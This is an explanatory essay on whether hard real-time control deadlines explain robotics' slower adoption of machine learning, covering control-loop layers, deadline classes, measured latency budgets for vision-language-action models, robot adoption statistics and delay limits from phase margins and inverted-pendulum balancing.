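# Why robotics adopted machine learning more slowly than other fields, and how far hard real-time control explains it

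## How robots are controlled, and the argument that timing held learning back

Robots run control loops, which read the sensors, compute a command, send it to the motors and start again, often hundreds or thousands of times a second. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the calculation themselves from equations that describe the machine, an approach called classical control. Machine learning replaces some or all of that calculation with a neural network trained on data or through practice in simulation.

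Neural networks transformed image recognition, speech recognition and translation during the 2010s. Many roboticists think their own field changed later, and a common explanation is timing. A robot that is losing its balance must react quickly, so according to this argument, a large network with an uncertain response time is unsuitable for the control loop that keeps the robot upright. How far the argument applies depends on the loop, because a robot has several and they run at very different speeds.

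### From an instruction to a motor current

To get a robot arm with seven joints, a gripper and a camera to put a cup on a shelf, for example, engineers divide the work among layers. Each layer runs faster than the one above it and handles a narrower part of the problem.

| Layer | Usual control rate | Time for one cycle | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task planning | about 1 Hz | about a second | the next step, such as "grasp the cup" |
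| Motion or vision-based control | tens to hundreds of Hz | a few to a hundred milliseconds | where the hand or the joints should go next |
| Joint control | about 1 kHz | about a millisecond | the effort each joint should make |
| Motor current control | 10 kHz or more | a tenth of a millisecond or less | voltage pulses for the motor |

Task planning breaks an instruction into steps. In Hi Robot, a system surveyed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large model issues a new subtask about once a second. If a subtask arrives a second late, the arm usually finishes its current step and waits. The delay slows the task, but does harm mainly when the scene has changed in the meantime, for instance because someone has picked up the cup.

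The next layer steers the hand towards the cup, often using camera images. In *MResT* (2024), for example, a system for manipulation with a Franka Panda arm, the cameras deliver 30 images a second and joint and force readings arrive at 100 Hz. The neural network that steers the arm runs at 75 Hz, so it computes two or three commands from each image. If this layer runs late, it acts on an old image, and if the cup has slid since then, the gripper closes where the cup used to be. If no new target arrives, the layers below hold the last one and the arm stops and starts.

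A joint controller compares where each joint is with where it should be and corrects the difference. In *MResT*, an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave like a spring around its target position, does this 1,000 times a second. The rate comes from the arm's interface. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, an outside computer can send torque, position or velocity commands at 1 kHz and receives joint measurements at the same rate. Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting* page for software that drives a Franka arm says the arm stops for safety if it receives no command in time for 20 steps in a row, which is a fiftieth of a second. The page lists two common causes, a processor that cannot finish the computation in time and a network that cannot deliver the result in time.

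A smaller lapse can occur without any error message. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, gives the example of a robot whose computer should send a command every 2 milliseconds. One command goes out late, 4 milliseconds after the previous one, and the next follows almost immediately, so the average rate is still correct. From outside, the fault looks like a badly trained network, so AI Engineer advises engineers to record the timing of the commands on the wire before they change the network.

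Motor control, the lowest layer, turns the desired motion into rapid voltage pulses. Current produces torque in an electric motor, so if this loop runs late, the torque drifts from the value used by the layer above, and the current can overshoot until the electronics shut the motor off. Bahls, Bihler and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing*, give a rate of 20 to 100 kHz for the lightweight arms they help build at the German Aerospace Center. Engineers reach this rate by running the computation on a dedicated chip inside the robot. The paper also gives 0.5 to 10 kHz for joint control and 0.5 to 3 kHz for Cartesian control, which governs the position and stiffness of the hand as a whole.

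They give mathematical convenience as part of the reason for such high rates. A digital controller samples in steps, but much of control theory, including the familiar conditions for stability, assumes that time is continuous. Designers can treat the stepped system as continuous if it samples fast enough and the computer keeps to its schedule with little jitter, which is variation in latency from one cycle to the next. How much delay a given machine can tolerate before it starts to oscillate is a separate calculation.

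Legged robots use similar layers and have less room for error, since a robot in mid-stride cannot stop and hold its position. *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control* (Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2019) describes the MIT Mini-Cheetah, a small four-legged robot that reached 3.7 metres a second. A planner running at about 30 Hz on the robot's own low-power computer calculates how hard each foot should push against the ground over one full gait cycle, treating the robot as a single lump of mass to keep the calculation short. Below it, a whole-body controller running at 500 Hz uses a detailed model of the body and limbs to compute joint commands, and below that the joint controllers run at 40 kHz. At top speed the robot travels about 12 centimetres between planner updates and less than one centimetre between whole-body controller updates.

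Kim and colleagues split the work this way because neither upper layer is enough on its own. The planner is too slow and its model too crude to control position well, while the whole-body controller computes only one time step ahead. Other groups had tried to plan ahead with a full model of the body, but their highly optimised programs barely reached 200 Hz.

The rates in the table are design conventions, and real machines depart from them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where robot arms learn manipulation tasks by practice, a learned controller running at 30 Hz sends commands to joint controllers running at only 100 Hz. The humanoid in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has a slow model for language and goals, a faster one that sets joint targets at 200 Hz, and a third learned component that handles balance and contact at 1 kHz.

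### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by how missing them affects the system. *Introduction to Real-time Systems* (Kay, 2016), a design document for ROS 2, describes the usual classification. ROS 2 is the second generation of the Robot Operating System, open-source software for building robots.

In a hard real-time system, even one missed deadline counts as a system failure. Kay's examples include aircraft autopilots. In a firm real-time system, a late result is worthless, but an occasional miss is tolerable. A robotic assembly line is firm because, if the arm computes its grasp too late and the part has gone past, the line can reject that part and carry on. In a soft real-time system, a late result keeps some of its value, as when a video stream stutters and recovers.

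None of these definitions includes speed. The term hard real-time applies to a loop that must answer once a second, without exception, but not to a program that usually answers in a microsecond with no upper limit. In a companion document, *Proposal for Implementation of Real-time Systems in ROS 2* (2016), Kay divides a real-time requirement into latency, which covers both the length of the cycle and its predictability, and failure mode, or how the system reacts to a missed deadline. Hard, firm and soft generally refer to the failure mode.

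Engineers disagree about where robots belong in this scheme. Kay lists spacecraft and planetary rovers as hard. In *ROS 2 and Real-time*, a discussion on the ROS forum, one contributor reserves "hard" for systems such as anti-lock brakes and aircraft control, and classes most professional and industrial robot control as firm. The contributor's list of firm systems includes collaborative arms, drone autopilots, most mobile robots and self-driving vehicles. The Franka arm doesn't fit neatly under either label, since it tolerates one missed command but stops after twenty.

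### How engineers and networks compute the command

The simplest common method is PID control, which works from the error *e*, the difference between the desired and the measured value:

command = K₁·*e* + K₂·(sum of *e* over time) + K₃·(rate of change of *e*)

An engineer tunes the three constants. The first term pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, the second removes persistent error, and the third damps the motion. PD control leaves out the second term, which uses the accumulated error. The computation takes a few multiplications and practically the same time in every cycle. In *ENPIRE*, PD control moves the six joints of each arm, and an added term offsets the arm's weight so that the PD terms correct only the remaining error.

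In each cycle, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the machine to find the short sequence of actions that best serves some objective. It carries out the first action, then solves the problem again from the new state. The Mini-Cheetah's planner, for example, penalises large forces and departures from the desired path, and forbids pushing at an angle that would make the foot slip. MPC is a classical control method, but it also has trouble computing actions fast enough. Kim and colleagues assumed small tilt angles to keep the problem easy to solve, and sped up the solver more than tenfold by dropping the variables for feet that were off the ground.

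Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such as one for moving forward quickly without falling. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which AI for robotics* that most trials take place in simulation because real robots break and provide too few trials. They credit the method with notable success in legged and flying robots. It is still difficult to choose a good reward and to overcome the sim-to-real gap, which is the loss of performance when the controller moves from the simulator to a physical machine.

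In imitation learning, a person performs the task or guides the robot through it, and the network learns to produce similar movements in similar situations. Billard and colleagues note that this has worked with small datasets, even for catching objects in flight, but that it has traditionally needed a skilled person to demonstrate the task, often over many sessions.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot actions. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. As Qin and colleagues explain, some VLAs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, express movements as tokens, the units in which language models write text. Others, such as π0, refine random noise into a smooth movement over several passes. A network with billions of parameters is too slow to run for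 every action, so many VLAs produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, each time they run.

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are training methods, and either can produce a small network or a very large one. Because learned models differ enormously in the amount of computation they require, it means little to claim that they can or cannot keep up with a control loop without saying which model and which loop.

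### The argument

Put in full, the explanation from timing has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Robotics took up learned models later than computer vision, speech recognition and language processing did.
2. Robot control must meet hard deadlines.
3. Learned models cannot meet those deadlines, or nobody can show that they meet them.
4. No other cause accounts for the delay.

Therefore, hard real-time constraints explain why robotics adopted machine learning late.

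Roboticists often say that their field adopted machine learning slowly, which is the argument's first premise. *Deep Predictive Learning* (2023) says the term "deep learning" arrived in robotics at a 2017 conference, and calls that late compared with other domains. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023) describes adoption as slow, and sometimes non-existent, where a machine must master several behaviours, and names robotics in particular.

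Papers that discuss robots' hard deadlines usually also discuss the failure of learned models to meet them. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that take instructions in language, makes the point most plainly. It explains that each control cycle has a fixed time for sensing, computing and acting. A larger model can exceed that time, causing jitter and loss of stability, especially when the robot is touching something. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), written at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, begins by contrasting robots with other uses of AI. A slow chatbot annoys its user, but a slow robot may spill hot coffee in someone's lap because the world keeps moving while the model computes.

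Researchers have also long listed timing as an obstacle. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) observe that reinforcement learning had spread much more slowly in real-world problems than in simulated ones, and they give nine reasons. Two of these concern time. The controller must compute its output at the system's control rate, and sensors and actuators add their own delays. An earlier list for robots, by Todd Hester and Peter Stone, had only four entries, including the same two.

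None of these authors asserts the fourth premise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give seven reasons not directly related to deadlines, including the scarcity of training samples and the difficulty of specifying a reward. Billard and colleagues warn that methods from games and text generation will not carry over readily to real-time control, but they also treat the lack of data as an intrinsic limitation of robot learning. The argument still needs the fourth premise, because the other three would establish only that timing was an obstacle, and a field can face several obstacles at once, any of which might have been enough to hold it back.

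### Four meanings of "real-time constraint"

The claim that real-time constraints kept learning out of robots can mean at least four different things, and each requires different evidence to show that learned models fall short.

The most common meaning is latency, the time from a sensor reading to the resulting motor command, and the complaint is that the model is too slow. Black and colleagues give figures for two vision-language-action models (VLAs). π0 is meant to run at a control rate of 50 Hz, or 20 milliseconds a cycle, but the first stage of its computation alone takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. OpenVLA still took 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, or about sixteen cycles of the same loop, after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Extra computers do not necessarily help. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement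 learning* (2020) distinguishes latency from throughput. With copies of a model on several machines, a system can process every observation as it arrives, but each answer may still come too late.

A second complaint concerns determinism. Kay defines a deterministic system as one that always gives the same output for the same input, but in arguments about deadlines the word usually means that the computation always finishes within a known time limit. For a hard deadline, a network that averages 2 milliseconds but occasionally takes 50 may be a worse choice than one that takes 300 in every cycle, because its timing is less predictable. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) describes the classical remedy for simple systems, a time budget based on the worst-case execution time, and how tasks that share a processor can disrupt it. In one of its examples, ordinary flight-control software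 for small drones showed significant jitter in its control rate, and a version with guaranteed scheduling improved response time by 60% in some scenarios.

Sensor-to-actuator timing includes physical delays as well as computation. Even if the controller computed instantly, a camera would need time to expose and transmit an image, and a motor or brake would need time to respond. Hester and Stone worked with a robot vehicle whose brakes reacted with a long delay, and they gave the learning algorithm a record of its recent actions so that it could learn the delay too. Joints also need a common clock to act at the same instant. Bahls and colleagues point out that the parts of a robot usually don't have one, so engineers must build it into the communication system.

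The last issue is certification, or what a manufacturer can prove to a regulator or safety assessor. Billard and colleagues write that no regulatory agency would approve robots for safety-critical work unless it could predict their behaviour, and that engineers cannot yet explain and correct the failures of deep learning that works without a model of the machine. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) raises the related question of how far to trust a network's predictions when a single misclassification can be catastrophic. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told an audience that "safety-critical applications demand something deeper than trial-and-error learning," according to The Robot Report.

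This stems from an old difference between control theory, which designs for the worst case, and machine learning, which designs for the average one. Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, described the difference in an interview published as *Machine learning in the wild* (Beyer, 2015), using a sum of twenty numbers, each plus one or minus one. The largest possible total is 20, but if coin tosses decide the signs, the total is more often around five, and the chance of reaching 20 is about one in a million. A method that assumes random signs can achieve much more than one that must prepare for 20, and for an image search it is sensible to accept the rare failure. For a self-driving car, Recht said, one bad decision can cause serious injury. The worst-case guarantee he has in mind covers what the controller commands as well as when, so a network could meet every deadline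 without providing it.

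## Whether robotics was in fact slower

Robotics took up learned models later than vision, speech and language did for some kinds of adoption, but for others this is doubtful. A field can adopt machine learning in research papers, in filmed demonstrations that only have to work once, in pilots at customers' sites, or in machines bought for the work they do. Several years can pass between one and the next, and people who call robotics slow seldom say which they mean. The date in *Deep Predictive Learning*, for instance, is that of a 2017 research conference, which doesn't show what factories were using at the time.

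### Research and early products

Judged by its first papers, robotics was not late. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs published a neural network that read handwritten postcodes, and Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University published one that steered a van from camera images. Descendants of LeCun's network were reading cheques for American banks by the late 1990s, but Pomerleau's network never became a product.

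Most people who discuss the delay have a later change in mind, the move to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers and large amounts of training data. Michael Mangan, research director of the robotics company Opteran, dates that change in the company's *Reflections from RSS* (2023), an account of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. He gives 2012 for vision, when a network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in an image-recognition contest, and 2023 for language, citing ChatGPT. The language date is too late, because ChatGPT opened to the public in 2022 and Google had been using neural networks for translation since 2016.

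Robot vision switched to deep networks soon after image recognition did. A competition Amazon ran for warehouse robots, which had to pick assorted goods from a cluttered shelf, dates the switch fairly precisely. In 2015, the winning team, from Berlin, recognised the goods using visual features its engineers had chosen by hand, such as colour and height above the shelf. In 2016, a team from Delft won with a deep network.

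The table compares the robot layers with the other fields. The dates mark well-known results, and another historian could place most of them a year or two earlier or later.

| Field or robot layer | Turn in research | Early commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 2011: Microsoft cuts errors sharply with a deep network | 2012: voice search on Android phones |
| Image recognition | 2012: AlexNet | 2013: Google's photo search |
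| Translation | 2014: first competitive neural translators | 2016: Google Translate |
| Language understanding | 2018: Google's BERT model | 2019: Google's web search |
| Robot perception | 2016: Delft's win in the Amazon contest | 2018: a Skydio camera drone that follows people |
| Grasp selection | 2013: a Cornell network picks where to grip | about 2020: warehouse picking |
| Motion planning | 2018: a San Diego network proposes collision-free paths | no clear date |
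| Control of legs and joints | 2019: an ETH Zurich quadruped walks with a controller trained in simulation | by 2024: a learned component in Boston Dynamics' Spot |
| Task planning | 2022: a Google language model chooses a robot's next step | no clear date |

Robotics research adopted machine learning later than speech and image recognition did, though robot perception lagged by only about four years. The case that robotics lagged behind language research is weak. Cornell's grasping network appeared a year before the first competitive neural translation systems, and the ETH Zurich quadruped came only a year after BERT.

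Robotics looks slower in the last column. Google was using a deep network to search people's photos within a year of AlexNet. The learned component in Spot came about five years after the ETH Zurich result, and grasp selection took about seven years.

By 2023 robotics researchers had clearly turned to deep learning. Mangan describes the attempt to apply deep-learning models from vision and language to robots as the overarching theme of that year's conference, and he thought systems for sorting office waste and picking goods in warehouses were getting close to real use. He expected deep learning to stay confined to tasks where the job or the surroundings are constrained in some way. But his company, Opteran, sells an alternative based on algorithms reverse-engineered from natural brains, so his account of how far deep learning had spread in research is more credible than his prediction of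 its limits.

### Which layers changed first

If timing had been the main obstacle, learning should have entered the slowest layers first and spread to faster ones as networks and processors sped up. Some of the record fits this pattern. Learning entered perception, which only has to keep up with a camera, before it entered joint control. The motor current loop, the fastest layer, is still almost always classical.

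The top two layers, task planning and motion planning, don't fit this order, however. Task planners have more time to compute than any other part of the robot, yet learned task planning arrived three years after learned walking. An arm can often wait before it moves, so a motion planner that takes half a second is usable, but learned motion planners never displaced conventional ones the way learned vision displaced hand-designed features. The need for speed can't be what held back learning in either layer.

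Even where the sequence fits the timing explanation, with perception adopting learning before joint control, other explanations fit equally well. Robot perception could start from networks already trained on millions of labelled photographs from the web, and nobody had a comparable collection of joint torques. Hand-designed vision also worked poorly on cluttered shelves, so networks could improve on it a lot, while PD control already moved joints accurately. And a robot can usually try again after misjudging a grasp, but less often after misjudging a step. All of these would produce the same order, so the order alone cannot show that deadlines were responsible.

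Mangan's report from the conference gives some direct evidence of what buyers wanted. A panel of researchers from Samsung, Amazon, Toyota and XYZ Robotics broadly agreed that industry could use an imperfectly accurate model if its failures were safe and did not each require a person to step in. For example, a robot could set aside the packages it found hard to sort, and someone could deal with the whole batch the next day. The panel also argued that companies would quickly adopt a system nobody could interpret if it gave them a commercial advantage. Mangan's account does not mention deadlines, but this was one panel discussing sorting and picking, where a late answer does little harm. Engineers who balance walking robots might have listed different requirements.

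The split between layers also makes it harder to say what counts as adoption. A warehouse arm can use machine learning and still be under classical control. It may find an item with one neural network and choose a grip with another, then carry out the movement with a conventional planner and PD control.

### What the robot counts measure

The most widely used figures for machines in paid service come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China.

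These figures do not separate learned from classical control. Following the international standard, the IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes. It therefore counts an arm that repeats one weld all day the same way as an arm that uses a neural network to pick unfamiliar objects.

The stock of robots would also be slow to reflect a change in control method, even if the IFR recorded it. Google could move everyone who translated between two languages to a neural network on the same day, but factories keep their robot arms for years and have little reason to alter one that works. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. If all of those robots used learned control, and the total stock grew by 9% again, they would make up only about 12% of the robots in factories at the end of the year.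 Some of the apparent lag of robotics behind software is the time it takes to replace machinery, which does not depend on whether a network can meet a real-time deadline.

Service robots, which work outside manufacturing in places such as hospitals, hotels and warehouses, are newer and might be expected to use more learning. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional models in 2025. Nearly half, 117,500, were for transport and logistics. The next largest group, hospitality, includes telepresence robots, which a person drives remotely. Sales of consumer robots reached almost 34.2 million, mostly household machines.

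This is a count of units sold in one year, so it cannot be added to the 5 million factory robots, which are a stock. It also covers only the 238 suppliers in the IFR's sample, and the IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. A year earlier, the IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) listed 944 producers of service robots, although many of those were still raising money or building prototypes. The sample changes from year to year, and the IFR strongly discourages comparisons between editions. Like the factory figures, the count is not broken down by type of control.

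### Humanoids in paid work

Humanoids are a natural place to look for learned control of movement, but they get far more attention than their numbers justify. The IFR reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, counting those taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial or professional use beyond research and entertainment. Factories installed roughly 85 industrial robots for each humanoid sold.

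The figure of 7,000 does not show how many of the robots were doing productive work, since a robot may spend its first year in a pilot project or in storage. The IFR describes most current applications as specialised and says they often require teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. A humanoid whose hands follow a human operator may still balance with a learned controller, so its balance could count as learned control and its hands as manual control. The IFR lists weak business cases, safety standards, and high training and maintenance costs among the obstacles to wider use.

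There is no reliable count of humanoids in paid work in late 2026. The IFR has begun inviting manufacturers to join a dedicated humanoid survey, which may eventually provide one. For now, most of the numbers come from companies that sell robots. In Koetsier's interview *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (2026), Arnaud Robert, president of Hexagon Robotics, discussed a plan with the German parts maker Schaeffler that could eventually reach 1,000 robots. That would be about a seventh of all the full-size humanoids the IFR counted in 2025. Robert also described more modest work at BMW, where a robot picks up a car spoiler on one production line and takes it to another about a hundred feet away.

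According to the same interview, Hexagon pays most attention to cycle time, which is how long the robot takes to complete the job once, and to how often a human has to intervene. These measures help distinguish a pilot from a working machine, because a robot can do well in a demonstration and badly on both. If manufacturers published these two numbers, outsiders could work out how many of their robots were doing useful work, but sales figures and announcements rarely include them.

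Investment is no substitute for such a count. *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of humanoid companies to the stock market. Both stories are about what investors expect humanoids to do later. Vendors' estimates of the market for "AI robots" have a further weakness, because the vendor decides what counts as AI.

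### What surveys of companies measure

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asks firms with ten or more employees which kinds of AI they use. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a summary on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that 7.7% used some form of AI in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025. Polozova and Salikhov (2026) calculate in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry* that the share among manufacturers rose from 6.93% to 17.27% over the same period, with all of the increase coming after 2023.

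The second figure includes any manufacturer whose marketing department uses a text generator, so it does not measure the share of factories with intelligent robots. One of the technologies on the list is "robotic process automation", which is office software for routine tasks such as copying data between forms and involves no robot. The differences between industries also suggest that the figure does not track the use of robots. In Polozova and Salikhov's figures, drug makers have the highest share, at 41%. Transport equipment, which includes cars, has the lowest share of the high-technology industries, at about 24%, although the car industry is the largest user of industrial robots in Germany, Europe's biggest robot market.

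According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, Eurostat has a narrower category for AI that lets machines move by making their own decisions from observing their surroundings, which includes autonomous robots and self-driving vehicles. The news site TechRound reports that 3% of firms used the most common type of AI, software that automates workflows or helps with decisions, so at most 3% had autonomous machines. That figure appears to come from the 2023 survey, when about 8% of firms used AI of any kind, so at most three in eight AI-using firms had an autonomous machine.

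Eurostat's category is the closest thing to an official measure of AI in robots, but even an exact figure for it would not show whether robotics adopted machine learning more slowly than other fields. The percentages are shares of all firms, and most firms have no use for a robot, while nearly all have text to read. A fair test would compare the share of robot owners that use learned models with, say, the share of translation services that do. The survey also does not separate AI used for perception from AI used for control. The category could include both a delivery cart that recognises people with a neural network but steers by classical control and one that learned to steer.

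Nobody has a good count of robots under learned control. Even if all 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 had learned controllers and were at work, they would equal only 0.14% of the industrial stock. The share of robots using machine learning could be higher, because an unknown number of the 5 million industrial arms already use learned vision or grasping. The claim that robotics as a whole adopted machine learning late is therefore plausible for machines in paid service, but nobody has measured it. The product dates support a narrower claim, that learned control of movement reached customers several years after learned vision, speech and translation did. Hard deadlines might explain this delay, which does not include robot perception, where the delay was short, or task planning, where waiting a second is usually harmless.

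## How much delay a control loop can bear

Hard deadlines can only explain why learned movement control arrived late if they are too short for a neural network to meet. Engineers can calculate these deadlines using control theory. The tolerable delay ranges from under 2 milliseconds to several tenths of a second, depending on the machine and how stiffly the controller holds it.

### Where the milliseconds go

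To find out whether a loop is stable, engineers count latency from the moment something happens to the moment the robot moves in response. The total has five parts:

latency = sensing + transport + computation + actuation + half a control period

Sensing is the time a camera or joint sensor takes to make a measurement, and transport is the time the data take to travel through cables and software. Actuation is the time between a command and the actual motion. The half period arises because a robot holds each command until the next one arrives, so the controller sent the current command half a cycle ago on average. This adds 10 milliseconds at 50 Hz and half a millisecond at 1 kHz.

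Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, measured most of these parts on a two-armed, clothes-folding robot controlled by the VLA π0.5. They moved its joints in small, regular waves beside a screen showing a clock, filmed both, and compared the film with the computer's records.

| Part of the delay | Average time |
|---|---|
| Between taking an image and time-stamping it | 17.7 ms |
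| Between the time stamp and the image's arrival at the computer | 32.8 ms |
| Model computation | 61.6 ms |
| Between a command and the motion | 15.3 ms |
| Total from image to motion | 127.4 ms |

The model accounts for just under half of the total delay. Wu and colleagues then cut its computation to 22 milliseconds by refining each movement in two passes instead of ten. This made the model nearly three times as fast but shortened the total delay by only 31%. Even if the model took no time, 66 milliseconds would remain. These figures exclude preprocessing, queues and the half period. Joint readings took a separate path and arrived after 26.4 milliseconds, so the model was combining an image about 50 milliseconds old with joint positions about half that age.

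Smoothing a noisy signal also adds delay. In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) had people balance a simulated stick with a computer mouse. They put the delay of their equipment at 122 milliseconds. A filter that smoothed the mouse signal added 50 milliseconds of that, six times as much as the screen's refresh cycle.

### A fast loop can run on old data

Control rate is how often a loop computes a command. A high rate does not guarantee fresh data, and neither does high throughput. For example, a joint controller running at 1 kHz on readings 26 milliseconds old sends 26 commands before the effect of the first appears in its readings.

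Ace, a table tennis robot with a learned controller, shows that perception delay can exceed the time between camera frames. Its ordinary cameras run at 200 Hz, or one image every 5 milliseconds, but Sony AI gives its perception latency as 10.2 milliseconds. The cameras therefore take two more images before the controller receives the ball's position from the first. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the robot's total reaction time as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for elite human players. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 40 centimetres in the robot's reaction time and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, in the human's.

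*Robotic Table Tennis* (2023) describes an earlier robot built at Google. The researchers tested three well-trained controllers, slowing the cameras in some trials and delaying the observations in others without changing the camera rate. The robot played about as well as before until the cameras fell to 50 frames a second or the latency reached 150 milliseconds. Beyond either point, it swung too late and nearly every ball went into the net. Returning balls from a throwing machine, as the robot did here, is easier than playing a match, but tolerating a delay of over a tenth of a second is still surprising in such a fast sport.

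### Why a late correction makes things worse

A feedback controller pushes against an error, but if the error changes direction before the push arrives, the push adds to it. Suppose a joint shakes back and forth ten times a second, and its controller pushes against its velocity. If the push arrives 50 milliseconds late, which is half a cycle, the joint has reversed and the push speeds it up. Each cycle adds energy, so the shaking grows. Shorter delays also do harm, because they add to the lag already caused by the motor and the joint's mass.

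Engineers express lag as an angle, where a full cycle is 360 degrees, or 2π radians. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians to a motion at frequency ω. The same delay therefore affects fast motions far more than slow ones.

The critical place is the crossover frequency, at which a disturbance travels once round the loop and comes back the same size. If the lag there reaches 180 degrees, the correction reinforces the disturbance and the loop oscillates. The amount of lag still available before that happens is the phase margin, φ. Dividing it by the frequency gives the longest extra delay the loop can take:

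τ = φ/ω

*Limitations for SISO systems*, a set of course notes on control, gives 30 degrees as a commonly required phase margin. A loop with that margin becomes unstable once the extra delay reaches 30 degrees, or a twelfth of a cycle, at the crossover frequency. The last column of the table shows the control rate at which the half-period delay alone would use up the whole margin.

| Crossover frequency | Delay that uses up 30 degrees | Control rate at which holding commands uses all of it |
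|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 83 ms | 6 Hz |
| 10 Hz | 8.3 ms | 60 Hz |
| 50 Hz | 1.7 ms | 300 Hz |

Crossover frequency and control rate are easy to confuse because both are measured in hertz. A joint loop that runs at 1 kHz may correct motions only up to a few tens of hertz. The higher rate is partly there to keep the half-period delay small, which leaves more of the delay the loop can tolerate for sensing and computing.

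The formula also bears on the argument's second premise, that robots must meet hard deadlines. *Adaptive Control* advises designing a controller to tolerate at least one sampling period of extra delay, or three quarters of one at the minimum. A loop with a full period's margin stays stable even if every command arrives almost a cycle late, so a single late command is unlikely to destabilize the robot. In such a loop, a missed deadline is a failure because the designers or the safety rules define it as one. The calculation assumes a constant delay, though, and a delay that varies from cycle to cycle must be analyzed separately.

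### Balancing

A robot on two legs or two wheels will fall over without control, so it seems an obvious case for short deadlines. The standard simplified model is an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a light rod of length *l* that pivots at the bottom. If φ now stands for the angle of lean, and the controller uses PD control on measurements that are τ seconds old, the motion follows

φ″(t) = (g/l)·φ(t) − p·φ(t − τ) − d·φ′(t − τ)

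Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The first term on the right is gravity pulling the weight further over. The other two are the controller's responses to the lean and to the speed of the lean, with strengths p and d.

Stepan (2009), in *Delay effects in the human sensory system during balancing*, works out when suitable values of p and d exist. The strength p must exceed g/l, or the controller cannot overcome gravity. It also has an upper limit, because strong corrections that arrive late overshoot and set up a growing swing. For slow swings of frequency ω, that limit is close to

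g/l + (1 − gτ²/2l)·ω²

A usable range exists only if this upper limit lies above g/l, so the expression in brackets must be positive. This gives the bound

τ < √(2l/g)

For a 1-metre pendulum, the bound is 0.45 seconds. With a longer delay, no choice of p and d keeps the pendulum up. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) derives the same bound by a different method. Stepan also finds it without knowing the machine's mass or shape, by hanging the structure upside down, timing one small back-and-forth swing, and dividing that time by π√2, or about 4.4.

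Since the tolerable delay grows with the square root of the stick's length, the length of the shortest stick a person can balance should grow with the square of the delay. Kovacs and colleagues tested this with 27 people by adding delay to the simulation in steps of 50 milliseconds, and the results matched this prediction.

Many large models could produce an answer within 0.45 seconds, but a robot needs a margin below that limit. Near the limit, the range of workable values for p and d shrinks towards a single pair, and any error in either one makes the robot fall. Kovacs and colleagues calculated the effect for a fixed delay. With perfect settings, the shortest stick that stays up is 0.71 metres long. If the controller has to tolerate a 10% error in p, the stick must be at least 1.67 metres long, and for a 50% error, 6.4 metres. By the same scaling, the maximum delay for the 1-metre pendulum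 falls from 0.45 seconds to 0.29 seconds for a 10% error and 0.15 seconds for a 50% error.

The usual design rules lead to a similar figure. *Limitations for SISO systems* recommends that a controller's bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which it works well, be more than twice the rate at which the uncontrolled machine falls. For a 1-metre pendulum, this rate is about 3.1 per second. The crossover frequency must also stay below 1/τ, where τ is the delay. If the bandwidth and crossover frequency are about equal, the delay must be under 0.16 seconds. This limit depends heavily on how large a safety margin the designer wants. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) gives looser versions of both rules, which together would allow a delay of 0.51 seconds, more than PD control can tolerate.

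Real balancing is also harder than the equation implies, because the equation assumes small angles and a motor that can always push hard enough. If a pendulum is momentarily still at a lean of 5 degrees and the first correction arrives 0.45 seconds later, the lean will have grown to about 11 degrees, and the robot may lack the torque or the floor space to recover. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the lean would hardly have changed.

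The tolerable delay also depends on the pole's shape and how it is supported. Kovacs and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 0.37 seconds for a uniform 1-metre pole. Stepan's equations give 0.18 seconds if the same pole stands on a light support that the controller pushes sideways, as a fingertip does. Stepan puts the shortest stick a person can balance by hand in practice at about 30 centimetres, for which the tolerable delay is about 0.1 seconds.

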